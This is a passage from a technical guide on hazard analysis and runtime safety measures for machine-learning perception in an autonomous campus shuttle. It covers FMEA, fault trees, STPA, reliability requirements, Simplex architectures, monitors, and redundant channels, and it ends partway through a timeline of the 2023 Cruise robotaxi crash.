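| Harm | Injury or damage | The shuttle hits the student |

This sequence can stop at any step. The backup may brake before the wrong output causes hazardous behaviour, or the student may hear the shuttle and step back. ISO therefore distinguishes insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only in combination with others. Its example is a car that steers itself on a highway while the driver supervises. An accident happens only if the car steers wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and the driver-monitoring camera fails to detect the inattention.

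The same chain applies to unnecessary actions. In another of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever caused this error, perhaps the sign's position on a bend.

People can contribute to the harm without causing the hazardous behaviour. ISO mentions a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt in a moving automated car. Unbuckling cannot make the car brake wrongly, but it makes the injury worse if the car does. The shuttle's developer has to treat passengers who stand up before the stop in the same way, because this behaviour is foreseeable.

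### Three methods applied to the shuttle

Engineers need a method for finding the chain of events that could lead to an accident before it happens, when the chain is harder to identify than it is afterwards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that people who build products with machine learning seldom look for hazards in advance, although established methods exist.

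Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers can also apply to a training process, starts here from the parts of the shuttle.

| Part | Failure | Effect on the shuttle | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Repeats an old image | It does not brake for anyone who has since stepped onto the road | Successive images are identical |
| Detector | Misses a person in one image | Usually none, because the rules keep the track | The next image contains the person |
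| Detector | Misses a person in every image | It does not brake | Only another sensor would show it |
| Detector | Reports a person who is not there | It stops hard and a standing passenger may fall | The log contains stops with an empty road |
| Tracking rules | Swap the tracks of two people who pass each other | It predicts the wrong movement and may brake late | Both tracks change speed abruptly |

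Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) typically finds failures such as a frozen camera. The detector works correctly on the old image, so an engineer who considered only its accuracy would not look for this failure. FMEA is weaker at finding combinations of failures, since engineers usually consider one failure at a time.

A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. For a shuttle, the top of the tree might be "the shuttle hits a person in its path". A collision requires the main braking function *and* the backup to fail. The main function fails if the detector misses the person, *or* the rules drop the track, *or* the brakes do not work. If each function fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in a million. But when the engineers draw the branch for the backup, they find that the backup uses the same brakes. If those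 brakes fail in one encounter in 100,000, the chance of a collision is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the first estimate.

A trained model is hard to include in a fault tree, because aviation practice puts only hardware failures at the bottom and leaves out software errors. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) nevertheless includes a model's misses, since chance enters through the inputs even if the model is deterministic. The paper also corrects an earlier fault tree for the aircraft system it analyses, which warns pilots about restricted areas. A warning can be missing while all the equipment is running, if the model fails to detect a sign, but the earlier tree treated a missing warning as equivalent to a loss of the warning function.

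STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command in the diagram, they ask when it would be unsafe. The method's handbook lists four ways a command can be unsafe, which *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* summarises in a case study of a smoke alarm. The table applies them to the shuttle's brake command.

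| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The shuttle does not brake for a person on the road |
| Given when it creates a hazard | It brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag, and a passenger falls |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts braking 5 metres from a person, although it needs about 8 metres to stop |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It stops for a child, loses sight of her when she crouches in front of the bumper, and releases the brakes half a second later |

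The braking command is correct but comes too late, as Uber's braking did in Tempe after its one-second pause. A test that checks only whether the shuttle brakes would miss the delay. The crouching child hazard is harder to find with the other two methods, because the camera, the detector and the half-second rule all work as intended.

The diagram also includes people. Suppose a remote operator can restart the shuttle after an emergency stop, using video that arrives two seconds late. The operator sees an empty road and presses the button, but someone has walked in front of the shuttle in those two seconds. This hazard arises even though nobody has made a mistake and no part has failed. ISO 21448 covers such remote assistance when it can lead to a hazard.

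| Problem | FMEA | Fault tree for a collision | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera repeats an old image | Found under "camera" | Found only if someone follows the branch that far | Found only if someone asks why the brake command is missing |
| Both braking functions use the same brakes | Easy to miss | Found, with its effect on the probability | Visible in the diagram, but without a probability |
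| The operator restarts the shuttle on old video | Missed if the delay is within specification | Easy to miss | Found |
| A hard stop injures a passenger | Found | Missed, because it is a different harm | Found |

The table shows where each method directs an analyst's attention, but a good analyst could find all four problems with any of them. The shuttle's developer could begin with STPA, which needs only a control diagram, and then draw fault trees for the most serious hazards found. FMEA is most useful later, when the team knows which parts it will use.

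### AI pathologies as prompts

None of these methods was designed for trained models, so engineers may not know what kinds of failure to ask about. Adelard proposes describing these failures in medical terms. A pathology is an unwanted behaviour typical of AI. Its cause lies in the algorithm, data or software, and its symptoms are what an operator or monitor can observe. The table lists questions about the shuttle and its maintenance, based on five pathologies that Adelard mentions.

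| Pathology | Question | Possible hazard | Possible symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the wrong features | Does the detector recognise students by their backpacks? | The shuttle does not brake for someone without one | None before the first miss |
| Data drift | Have people or buildings changed since training? | The detector misses more people each month | Confidence scores fall |
| Hallucination | Could a language model add a brake inspection that nobody did? | The shuttle runs with worn brakes | The summary has no matching work record |
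| Confirmation bias | Do the rules discard detections that contradict an existing track? | The shuttle expects a person to walk away after she has turned back | The log contains many discarded detections |
| Misplaced trust | Does the operator approve every restart? | The shuttle restarts with someone in front of it | Approvals come faster than anyone could check the video |

The prompts need to match the AI technique. A classifier does not hallucinate, as Adelard notes, but it can be consistently biased towards a wrong answer. A plausible wrong output may have no visible symptom, which makes human supervision a poor safeguard against it.

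Adelard suggests using the prompts alongside older guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other", which engineers apply to each flow in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). For the detections that reach the tracking rules, "more" might lead an engineer to consider a crowd of 200 people that fills the memory for tracks. The collection of pathologies is still small, and Adelard recommends research to extend it. For now it supplements the three methods and is most useful for the operator and the language model, which a conventional list of parts might leave out.

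### Turning a hazard into a requirement

A hazard such as "the shuttle does not brake for a person" gives a machine-learning engineer nothing to measure. The team has to work out how often the detector may fail. Suppose braking for a person is necessary 0.5 times an hour, and the developer can justify one missed stop per million hours as tolerable. The probability of a miss per encounter must then satisfy

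p ≤ 10⁻⁶ per hour / 0.5 per hour = 2 × 10⁻⁶

The limit is specific to this campus. On a busier campus, where the shuttle has to brake five times an hour, the same tolerable rate would require p ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Developers usually measure a detector's performance per frame, or single image. Suppose the shuttle has ten frames to find a person, one detection is enough, and the detector misses the person in 10 percent of frames. Whether the detector meets the limit depends on how the misses are distributed.

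| Distribution of misses | Chance of missing all ten frames | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 20,000 times lower |
| One person in 100,000 missed in every frame, otherwise independent | About 10⁻⁵ | 5 times higher |
| All ten frames missed or none | 0.1 | 50,000 times higher |

Per-frame accuracy is practically the same in all three rows, so it cannot show whether the detector is safe enough. The middle row shows that a group of people too small to affect the average is enough to break the limit.

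The requirement and the test therefore both have to apply to encounters. Showing that p is below 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 95 percent confidence takes about 1.5 million encounters without a miss, by the formula for failure-free tests. At 0.5 encounters an hour, that is 3 million hours of driving. The developer will have to divide the task between the detector and other safeguards so that no single component needs such a low failure probability.

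### Two published derivations

Pai does a calculation of this kind for the aircraft warning system. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxies, and alerts the pilots if it finds one. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as a minor failure and allows it 10⁻³ times per flight hour. The fault tree assigns part of this allowance to the model, giving it a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

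The system examines 12 frames and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six, so it misses the sign if seven or more detections fail. If frames are independent and each is missed with probability q, the chance of this is

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of 12. The limit is reached at q ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

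Pai acknowledges that successive frames are not independent, but argues that assuming independence serves only to set the requirements, which the team must then verify with realistic, correlated images. This is reasonable for the requirement on whole taxi operations, but not for the per-frame requirement. A model that misses one sign in ten in all 12 frames, and detects every other sign in every frame, meets the per-frame limit of 0.1 exactly, yet it misses signs 500 times as often as the safety assessment allows.

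The paper's sample size has the same limitation. The paper calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate the error per frame to within 0.012, but showing directly that the system misses fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs would take about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss. The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai plans to add.

In BSI's case study, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) traces the stop-sign requirements in the AMLAS example to driving conditions rather than a fault tree. Safety engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, then use the number of signs on a typical route to calculate the permissible chance of missing one. They work out how many detections the car needs from the frame rate and the decision software, and how early it needs them from its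 speed and worst-case braking. The result is the requirement to detect the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres.

Hawkins gives no figure for the tolerable number of misses and no calculation that leads to 95 percent. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles. A detector that misses a scattered 5 percent of frames would probably still find every sign, while one that completely misses every twentieth sign would miss five. Both satisfy the 95 percent requirement. Another requirement is meant to keep false detections below 1 percent of frames, but an engineer could read its wording as allowing them in up to 99 percent.

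The case study covers the other hazards better than Pai's paper does. False detections matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. If the component places a sign in the wrong position, the car may obey an instruction meant for another road. The shuttle's developer could take the list of requirements from Hawkins and the explicit arithmetic from Pai, and add a limit on misses per encounter.

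### Language models as assistants

This analysis takes experienced people a long time, so researchers have tried giving some of it to language models. The early results were poor. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly missed satellite hazards that human analysts had listed. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA and another systems-based method on their own. Neither model analysed the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers.

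Results are more encouraging when a model completes separate tasks within STPA. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested software that uses a model this way on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers, and concluded that language models can do these tasks with high accuracy. However, a model can get every entry right and still leave out unsafe actions. A model that works through a whole HAZOP has more chances to go wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios that models produced made sense.

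The largest recent trial, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,000 cases from car companies' hazard analyses and tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of them. Every case involved the same malfunction, unintended acceleration or torque. Given the road, weather, speeds and other traffic, the models had to describe the danger, identify who was at risk and rate the risk.

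With three worked examples in the prompt, the models named the people at risk almost perfectly. They were much worse at describing how the malfunction would lead to an accident in the given situation, where the best score was 0.2 out of 1. In one case the engineers described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote about a straight road and left out the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver can stop.

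The models also performed poorly at assigning the integrity level, which determines how strictly a company must develop the function. The best, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.261 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A few fixed rules scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased one dangerous error, wrongly rating a case as needing no special integrity level, from 14.9 to 41 percent of cases.

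These results are useful to anyone who wants a model to rate risks, but they show little about finding hazards, because Wu and colleagues supplied the malfunction and the situation. The ratings also depend on the engineers' judgement of how well a driver could react, and experts can disagree about that.

Software can make a model's analysis systematic. The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates an empty entry for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Across models from five companies, Tetteh and colleagues obtained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model also writes the list of controllers. If it omits the shuttle's remote operator, the tool creates no entries for the operator's commands, and the finished table still looks complete.

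Better source material may help language models miss fewer hazards. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems Using ASRS Reports* (2026) presents a tool that bases its scenarios on incident reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and gives reviewers the supporting evidence. In a small manufacturing trial by Fraunhofer IKS, a model that retrieved relevant documents and followed a fixed workflow saved experts time and did better at identifying hazards than an unmodified model, but it found fewer hazards than experts working alone.

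### Who should write the first list?

A model that finds only half of the hazards can still help if it finds different ones from the engineers. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this argument, on the grounds that people miss hazards through tiredness and habit, while a model's typical fault is to produce too many warnings. Suppose the engineers find 80 percent of the hazards and a model finds 50 percent. If their misses are independent, together they find

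1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 90 percent

However, engineers who read the model's list first may search less widely. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that they will spend most of their time checking what is on the list and will doubt any hazard the model did not mention. In the example, if reading the list lowers the engineers' own success rate to 55 percent, the combined rate is 77.5 percent, which is lower than the engineers would have achieved without the model.

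Siddique's figures for this effect are estimates, but an experiment on a related task supports the concern. In *The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026), students improved a draft diagram of the concepts in a software system. They kept 85 percent of the draft's correct concepts, but also 67 percent of the incorrect ones. Experienced safety engineers may be more critical than students, and the students were not looking for hazards.

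As an easy precaution, the shuttle's engineers should write their own list of hazards before they see the model's, and someone should then merge the two. Siddique recommends either this or using the model to look for gaps in a finished human analysis. The merge must include a check of each entry, because a long list of false hazards takes time away from the real ones.

### When is the list complete enough?

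Nobody can prove before deployment that a hazard list is complete. Siddique points out that some failure modes become known only through incidents, sometimes years after the design decisions. Agreement among experts does not prove completeness either, because they may share the same assumptions.

A team can show that it has worked through every part of a defined structure. For the shuttle, the team could claim to have considered all four types of unsafe action for every command in the control diagram. An assessor can check this claim, and can check the diagram separately by riding the shuttle, watching the operator and asking who else can affect the shuttle's movement.

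Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it was equally good at finding the hazards that the first team missed, its 30 hazards are 60 percent of the total:

total ≈ 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The teams have found 46 different hazards between them, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same things. For example, if neither has seen the campus during a night-time festival, the hazards of that night appear on neither list and do not affect the calculation. A language model is a doubtful second team because it may have learned from the textbooks that the engineers used, and so may overlook the same hazards.

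The estimate also depends on recognising when two entries describe the same hazard. When Tetteh and colleagues compared lists from different models, matching by shared words produced match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning. If the shuttle's developer overlooked half of the 24 matches, the estimated total would rise from 50 to 100.

The team should therefore claim completeness only for the structure it examined, with the estimate as supporting evidence. ISO 21448 has separate steps for the remaining risk from known and from unknown hazardous scenarios, so a developer who follows it still has work to do after finishing the list. Adelard also wants teams to decide in advance when to repeat the analysis. For the shuttle, reasons to repeat it could include a new stop on the route, a retrained detector, or a near miss that matches nothing on the list.

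## Reducing risk with limits, monitors and backups

Once a hazard is listed, the developer's most reliable response is to remove it, because a measure that depends on detecting something can fail to detect it. The table lists the options for the shuttle, starting with the one that needs the least detection while driving.

| Measure | What it must detect | Time available | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
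| Remove the hazard by fencing off the route | Damage to the fence | Hours, between inspections | People and shuttle stay apart |
| Narrow the ODD by excluding fog | Fog | Minutes before a trip, seconds during one | Parked, or stopped at the roadside |
| Bound the outputs with a lower top speed | Nothing, because the limit applies to every command | None needed | Moving slowly |
| Monitor the AI and override it | An obstacle ahead or an unsafe command | Until the shuttle is about 8 metres away | Stopped |
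| Add a second detection channel | A person whom the camera missed | The same | Stopped |
| Rely on a remote operator | Whether an alarm is real | Several seconds at least | Stopped until the operator releases the shuttle |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on rails or a dedicated track instead of sharing its route, so that it would hardly need to perceive pedestrians. But on a campus, a fenced track would need gates for people to cross, and the shuttle could still hit someone there.

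A narrower ODD helps only if the shuttle can detect when it is leaving the ODD. Adelard therefore suggests choosing limits that are easy to monitor, even if they exclude some conditions the AI could handle, or changing the surroundings to suit the AI. For example, the shuttle's developer could replace "good visibility" with a minimum light-meter reading and install lamps along the darkest stretch.

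Bounding the outputs does not require judging whether the AI is right. A line of conventional code can cap a value, or a physical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far. Capping the shuttle's speed at 10 km/h instead of 20 km/h would reduce its stopping distance from 7.9 metres to 2.7 metres, with braking at 3 m/s² as before. A limit chosen for one hazard can make another worse. Capping the braking at 1.5 m/s² would protect standing passengers, but the shuttle would then need 13.1 metres to stop from 20 km/h.

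Adelard also warns against claiming too much for bounded outputs. If every output within the limits is safe, a random number generator kept within them would be safe too, so the developer still has to show that the AI does its job well enough to justify using it.

### How the Simplex architecture works

Few hazards on an open campus can be removed by a fixed limit, because a speed that is safe on an empty road is dangerous behind a crossing pedestrian. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, adjusts the limit to the situation. It combines a capable controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can, and a switch between them. On the shuttle it would work like this:

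1. The capable controller, which uses AI, proposes an action, such as continuing at 20 km/h.
2. A verified check calculates where that action would take the shuttle before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still stop the shuttle safely from there, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the switch gives control to the simple controller, which brakes.

The safe region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still prevent harm. The switch must act before the shuttle leaves this region, because after that even perfect braking comes too late. If the check runs ten times a second, the shuttle can travel 0.6 metres between checks. Since the stopping distance is 7.9 metres, the switch must act while an obstacle is still at least 8.5 metres away.

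The safety proof works by induction. The shuttle starts in the safe region, and the check accepts only actions that keep it there. When the check rejects an action, the simple controller keeps the shuttle in the region instead. The proof holds whatever the AI proposes. But the check needs the obstacles' locations, and the developer wanted AI to find them.

Perception Simplex, a design for vehicles, finds obstacles with a conventional program that groups lidar measurements by their geometry. The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

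y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The program then detects a crouching child half a metre high from 20 metres away, which is ample. It detects a person lying on the road, 25 cm high, only from 7.5 metres. That is less than the 8.5 metres the shuttle needs, so the proof would require it to slow to about 18 km/h.

### What Synergistic Simplex changes

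Perception Simplex can only bring the vehicle to a full stop, and it may do so for a harmless obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the AI and the verified safety layer exchange information to avoid some of these stops.

When the safety layer finds an obstacle that the AI missed, it sends the obstacle's position to the AI so the AI can plan again. The vehicle follows the new plan if the plan passes the check and otherwise brakes. The AI also sends the safety layer its estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

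Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to use unverified AI outputs in this way. Bansal and colleagues prove that it preserves the guarantee of Perception Simplex under these conditions:

- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The vehicle starts in the safe region, where a safe braking action is always available.
- The sensors work, and obstacles stand still or move away from the vehicle.
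- The borrowed output is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither function uses the other's output, directly or through other functions.

The independence condition rules out the safety layer using anything that obstacle detection relies on, since one fault could then cause errors in both the AI and the safety layer. A common cause could still affect both. The tested vehicle used TransFuser++, a single neural network that produces both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections, so glare on the camera could spoil both outputs even though neither feeds the other.

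The guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection. Suppose lane detection fails as well. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes an accident directly, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The paper's formulas then give these accident probabilities:

| Design | Accident probability when both functions fail | With f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5 |
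|---|---|---|
| AI alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 55% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 32.5% |

The middle term of the last formula represents a new way for an accident to happen. If the AI draws the lane boundary on the wrong side of a parked car, Synergistic Simplex may only release the accelerator, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless argue that Synergistic Simplex introduces no new failure modes, because neither design's guarantee applies when the vehicle's lane boundaries are wrong.

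In the main experiment, the researchers made the AI miss a stationary obstacle in a driving simulator. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the vehicle's lane and ten times with it just outside.

| Position of the obstacle | AI alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | Collided every time | Stopped every time | Stopped every time |
| Just outside the lane | Completed 10 of 10 routes | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed 7 of 10 |

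Neither Simplex design had a collision, so the gain is in usefulness rather than safety. The safety claim depends on the proof, because twenty runs are too few to establish it. This experiment tested only the link from the AI to the safety layer. The researchers tested the link from the safety layer to the AI in a different simulator, where the vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes, but there is no result without that link to compare this with. They have not yet tested both links in one vehicle.

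The proof is hard to apply to the shuttle mainly because pedestrians move. The developer could have the safety layer treat anywhere a person might reach before the shuttle can stop as occupied. Stopping takes about 2.4 seconds, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers roughly 3.5 metres in that time. The shuttle would then have to slow down or stop for anyone within 3.5 metres of its path, and on a busy campus it could be slowed or stopped for most of the day.

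### Monitors that estimate whether the AI is reliable

Simplex checks the AI's proposed action. Other monitors examine the input or the model's internal state for signs that the AI is likely to be wrong. A common approach is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to a simulated platoon of automated vehicles that follow a human driver and read speed-limit signs. When the network classifies a sign, SafeML compares the image's pixel values with those of training images from the predicted class. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which the values in one set must change to match the other. It then estimates how often ordinary training data would be at least that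 far away, and flags the image if the estimate is 1 percent or less.

The flag goes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Other variables describe the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. The network uses these variables to calculate the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". Without SafeML, a misread sign could leave "fully safe" as the most likely state, at 42 percent. With a SafeML flag, "critical ML failure" became the most likely, at 42 or 54 percent depending on the speed, and the vehicle switched to a simpler form of cruise control.

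The network misread six of the ten signs in the results table, and SafeML flagged all six. It also flagged two of the four signs that the network read correctly. These are selected examples, so they do not give a detection rate. Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors.

One of the misread signs was in a very dark image, and darkness shows up in pixel values. A well-lit 30 km/h sign has much the same amounts of red, white and black as an 80 km/h sign, so a misreading in good light may be harder to catch.

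The paper also gives two versions of its flagging rule. The formula flags an image if any of its three colour channels is unusual, but one sentence of the text requires all three to be unusual. A 1 percent threshold flags about 1 percent of ordinary inputs in each channel, so the formula would flag between 1 and 3 percent of ordinary images, while requiring all three channels would flag at most 1 percent.

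Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from the hazard instead of the image. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. They draw a fault tree for a collision and look for conditions that could contribute to each event, such as fog, rain, a low sun or a wet road. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, in which each event becomes a variable and each "and" or "or" gate becomes a probability table.

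The network also uses information on how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how thoroughly the team tested the model, and how uncertain the model is. To estimate this uncertainty, the method runs the same image through the model several times, with different neurons switched off at random, and measures how much the outputs vary. While the car is driving, the network uses sensor readings of the current conditions to update its confidence estimate for the detector.

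This approach can lower confidence when there is fog, even if the detector's output shows no problem. However, experts supply the initial probabilities, so the result may be no better than their guesses. The measure of data coverage is also crude. It is the share of samples that show a relevant scenario, so a thousand nearly identical pictures from one rainy afternoon would raise it.

The researchers also learn ODD limits from simulations, and their printed example contains a conflict that a rule-set check would find. With suitable light and visibility, a car travelling at 60 km/h in rain of 1 cm an hour satisfies one rule that places it inside the ODD and another that places it outside. They demonstrate the method with a prototype software tool, so it is not yet known how many missed pedestrians such a monitor would prevent.

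Adelard advises against relying heavily on out-of-distribution detection at present. It also warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. A monitor that depends on the model's own outputs has many of the same problems as the model. The shuttle can use a warning from such a monitor as a reason to slow down, but it should not treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the road is clear.

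### The price of false alarms

A monitor also creates a hazard if it stops the shuttle without cause. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the chance of a false alarm is 0.0001 per check:

10 × 3,600 × 0.0001 = 3.6 false stops per hour

A monitor that checks ten times a second and is right 99.99 percent of the time when nothing is wrong would cause about 29 false stops in an eight-hour day. To cause only one in 1,000 hours, its chance of a false alarm on each check would have to be about 3 in 100 million.

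Designers have to weigh the false stops against the collisions that the monitor prevents. If the shuttle must brake for someone 0.5 times an hour and the detector misses one person in 1,000, the monitor is needed on average once every 2,000 hours. In that time it causes 7,200 false stops. If one hard stop in 1,000 throws a passenger to the floor, the monitor causes about seven falls for every person it catches that the detector missed.

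The developer can require two alarms in a row before the shuttle brakes. This delays braking by another 0.1 seconds, or 0.6 metres of travel. If false alarms were independent, it would reduce them to one in about 2,800 hours. But a reflection that causes one false alarm will often still be there 0.1 seconds later, so the real improvement is likely to be much smaller. It may help more to slow down at the first alarm and brake hard only if the alarm persists, provided the shuttle still stops in time.

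### Two channels and the failures they share

A second detection channel can catch people whom the first one misses. Suppose the camera and a lidar channel each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is

0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶

This satisfies the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter derived from the shuttle's tolerable risk. Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that disables both, such as heavy spray. Engineers call these common-cause failures and write the shared fraction as β:

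P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

The result is about 50 times the first estimate and 25 times the limit. If each channel missed only one person in 10,000, the estimate that assumes independent failures would fall by a factor of 100, but the estimate that includes shared failures would fall only by a factor of ten. With the original channels, the shuttle would meet its limit only if at most about 0.1 percent of misses were shared.

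Two networks trained separately on different images may still fail together, because some situations are hard for any model. Bloomfield and Rushby report evidence that groups of perception models are more reliable than their individual members, but they consider it naive to multiply the models' failure probabilities. Multiplying assumes independence, which nobody can feasibly validate, because showing that joint failures are extremely rare takes as much testing as showing that any other failure is.

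Hard situations can have a large effect even if the two networks have nothing else in common. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is hard to see, and each network misses such a pedestrian with probability 0.5 and any other pedestrian with probability 0.0005. Suppose also that, for any particular pedestrian, the two networks' errors are independent.

| Pedestrians | Share | One network misses | Both miss |
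|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to see | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Others | 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 |
| All together | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |

Both networks miss one pedestrian in 4,000, which is 250 times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. In general, if θ is the probability of missing a particular person and varies from person to person,

P(both miss) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The second term, the variance in how hard people are to detect, is zero only if everyone is equally hard to detect. A second camera network removes little of this variance, because darkness and dark clothes affect both networks. Lidar supplies its own light, so it may easily detect someone who is hard for the camera to see at night. Adding a channel that has different weaknesses is therefore more useful than training another of the same kind. The two channels also need separate power supplies, and separate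 brakes if the budget allows.

### Simple guards or a trustworthy AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to trust the AI as little as possible and to rely for assurance on simpler components that guard it, mainly because people can understand a simple guard almost completely, which makes test results more valuable. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours. If they already have good reason to be 95 percent confident that it contains no dangerous fault, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure.

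For a conventional guard, 10,000 hours of testing could therefore support the next 100,000 hours of operation. Ten guards running day and night would complete the tests in six weeks. This argument may not apply to an AI component, because nobody understands it well enough to justify the initial confidence.

The opposing view is that the AI itself needs assurance, because a simple guard cannot perceive everything the AI does. If it could, the developer would not need the AI. An emergency braking system can detect a solid object ahead, but it cannot tell a cardboard box from a concrete block or predict that a cyclist is about to turn. It also addresses only collisions ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic braking gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side collisions at junctions.

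A more sophisticated guard could check the AI's plan against a map of everything the AI has detected. Like the RSS formula for following distances, this check would depend on correct perception. Giving the guard its own AI perception would only move the assurance problem to the guard.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this and propose several layers, as in a nuclear power station. There, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when the plant nears the edge of its normal range, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a vehicle, the main AI would drive, a different AI would watch for danger, and a conventional emergency brake would be the last layer. The safety argument would rely mainly on the brake and give the AI layers little credit, but those layers would make crude emergency stops rare enough to tolerate.

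Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the ODD into small parts, each with its own simple guard. For example, a radar that triggers emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a fast road needs a guard that senses farther ahead and reduces speed early. Another component must recognise which part the vehicle is in. They expect this to be fairly simple, but the component has to be as reliable as the guards.

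For the shuttle, the layered design is the better choice. At 20 km/h, a lidar guard has to detect obstacles only up to about 8.5 metres ahead, and stopping is usually an acceptable response. On a motorway, a simple guard would have to recognise obstacles at much greater distances, and a sudden stop could cause a crash, so the safety argument would have to depend more on the AI. The shuttle's detector still needs to be assured, even with the guard in place. If the detector missed one person in ten instead of one in 1,000, the guard would face 100 times as many emergencies, and its rare failures would injure 100 times as many people.

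### When the planned safe response causes harm

All of these designs end by putting the system in a safe state, usually a stop. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows that engineers can choose the wrong state. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) filed investigation reports with a California regulator, including a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the reports' timelines into one.

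| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the woman at 30 km/h, and its software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
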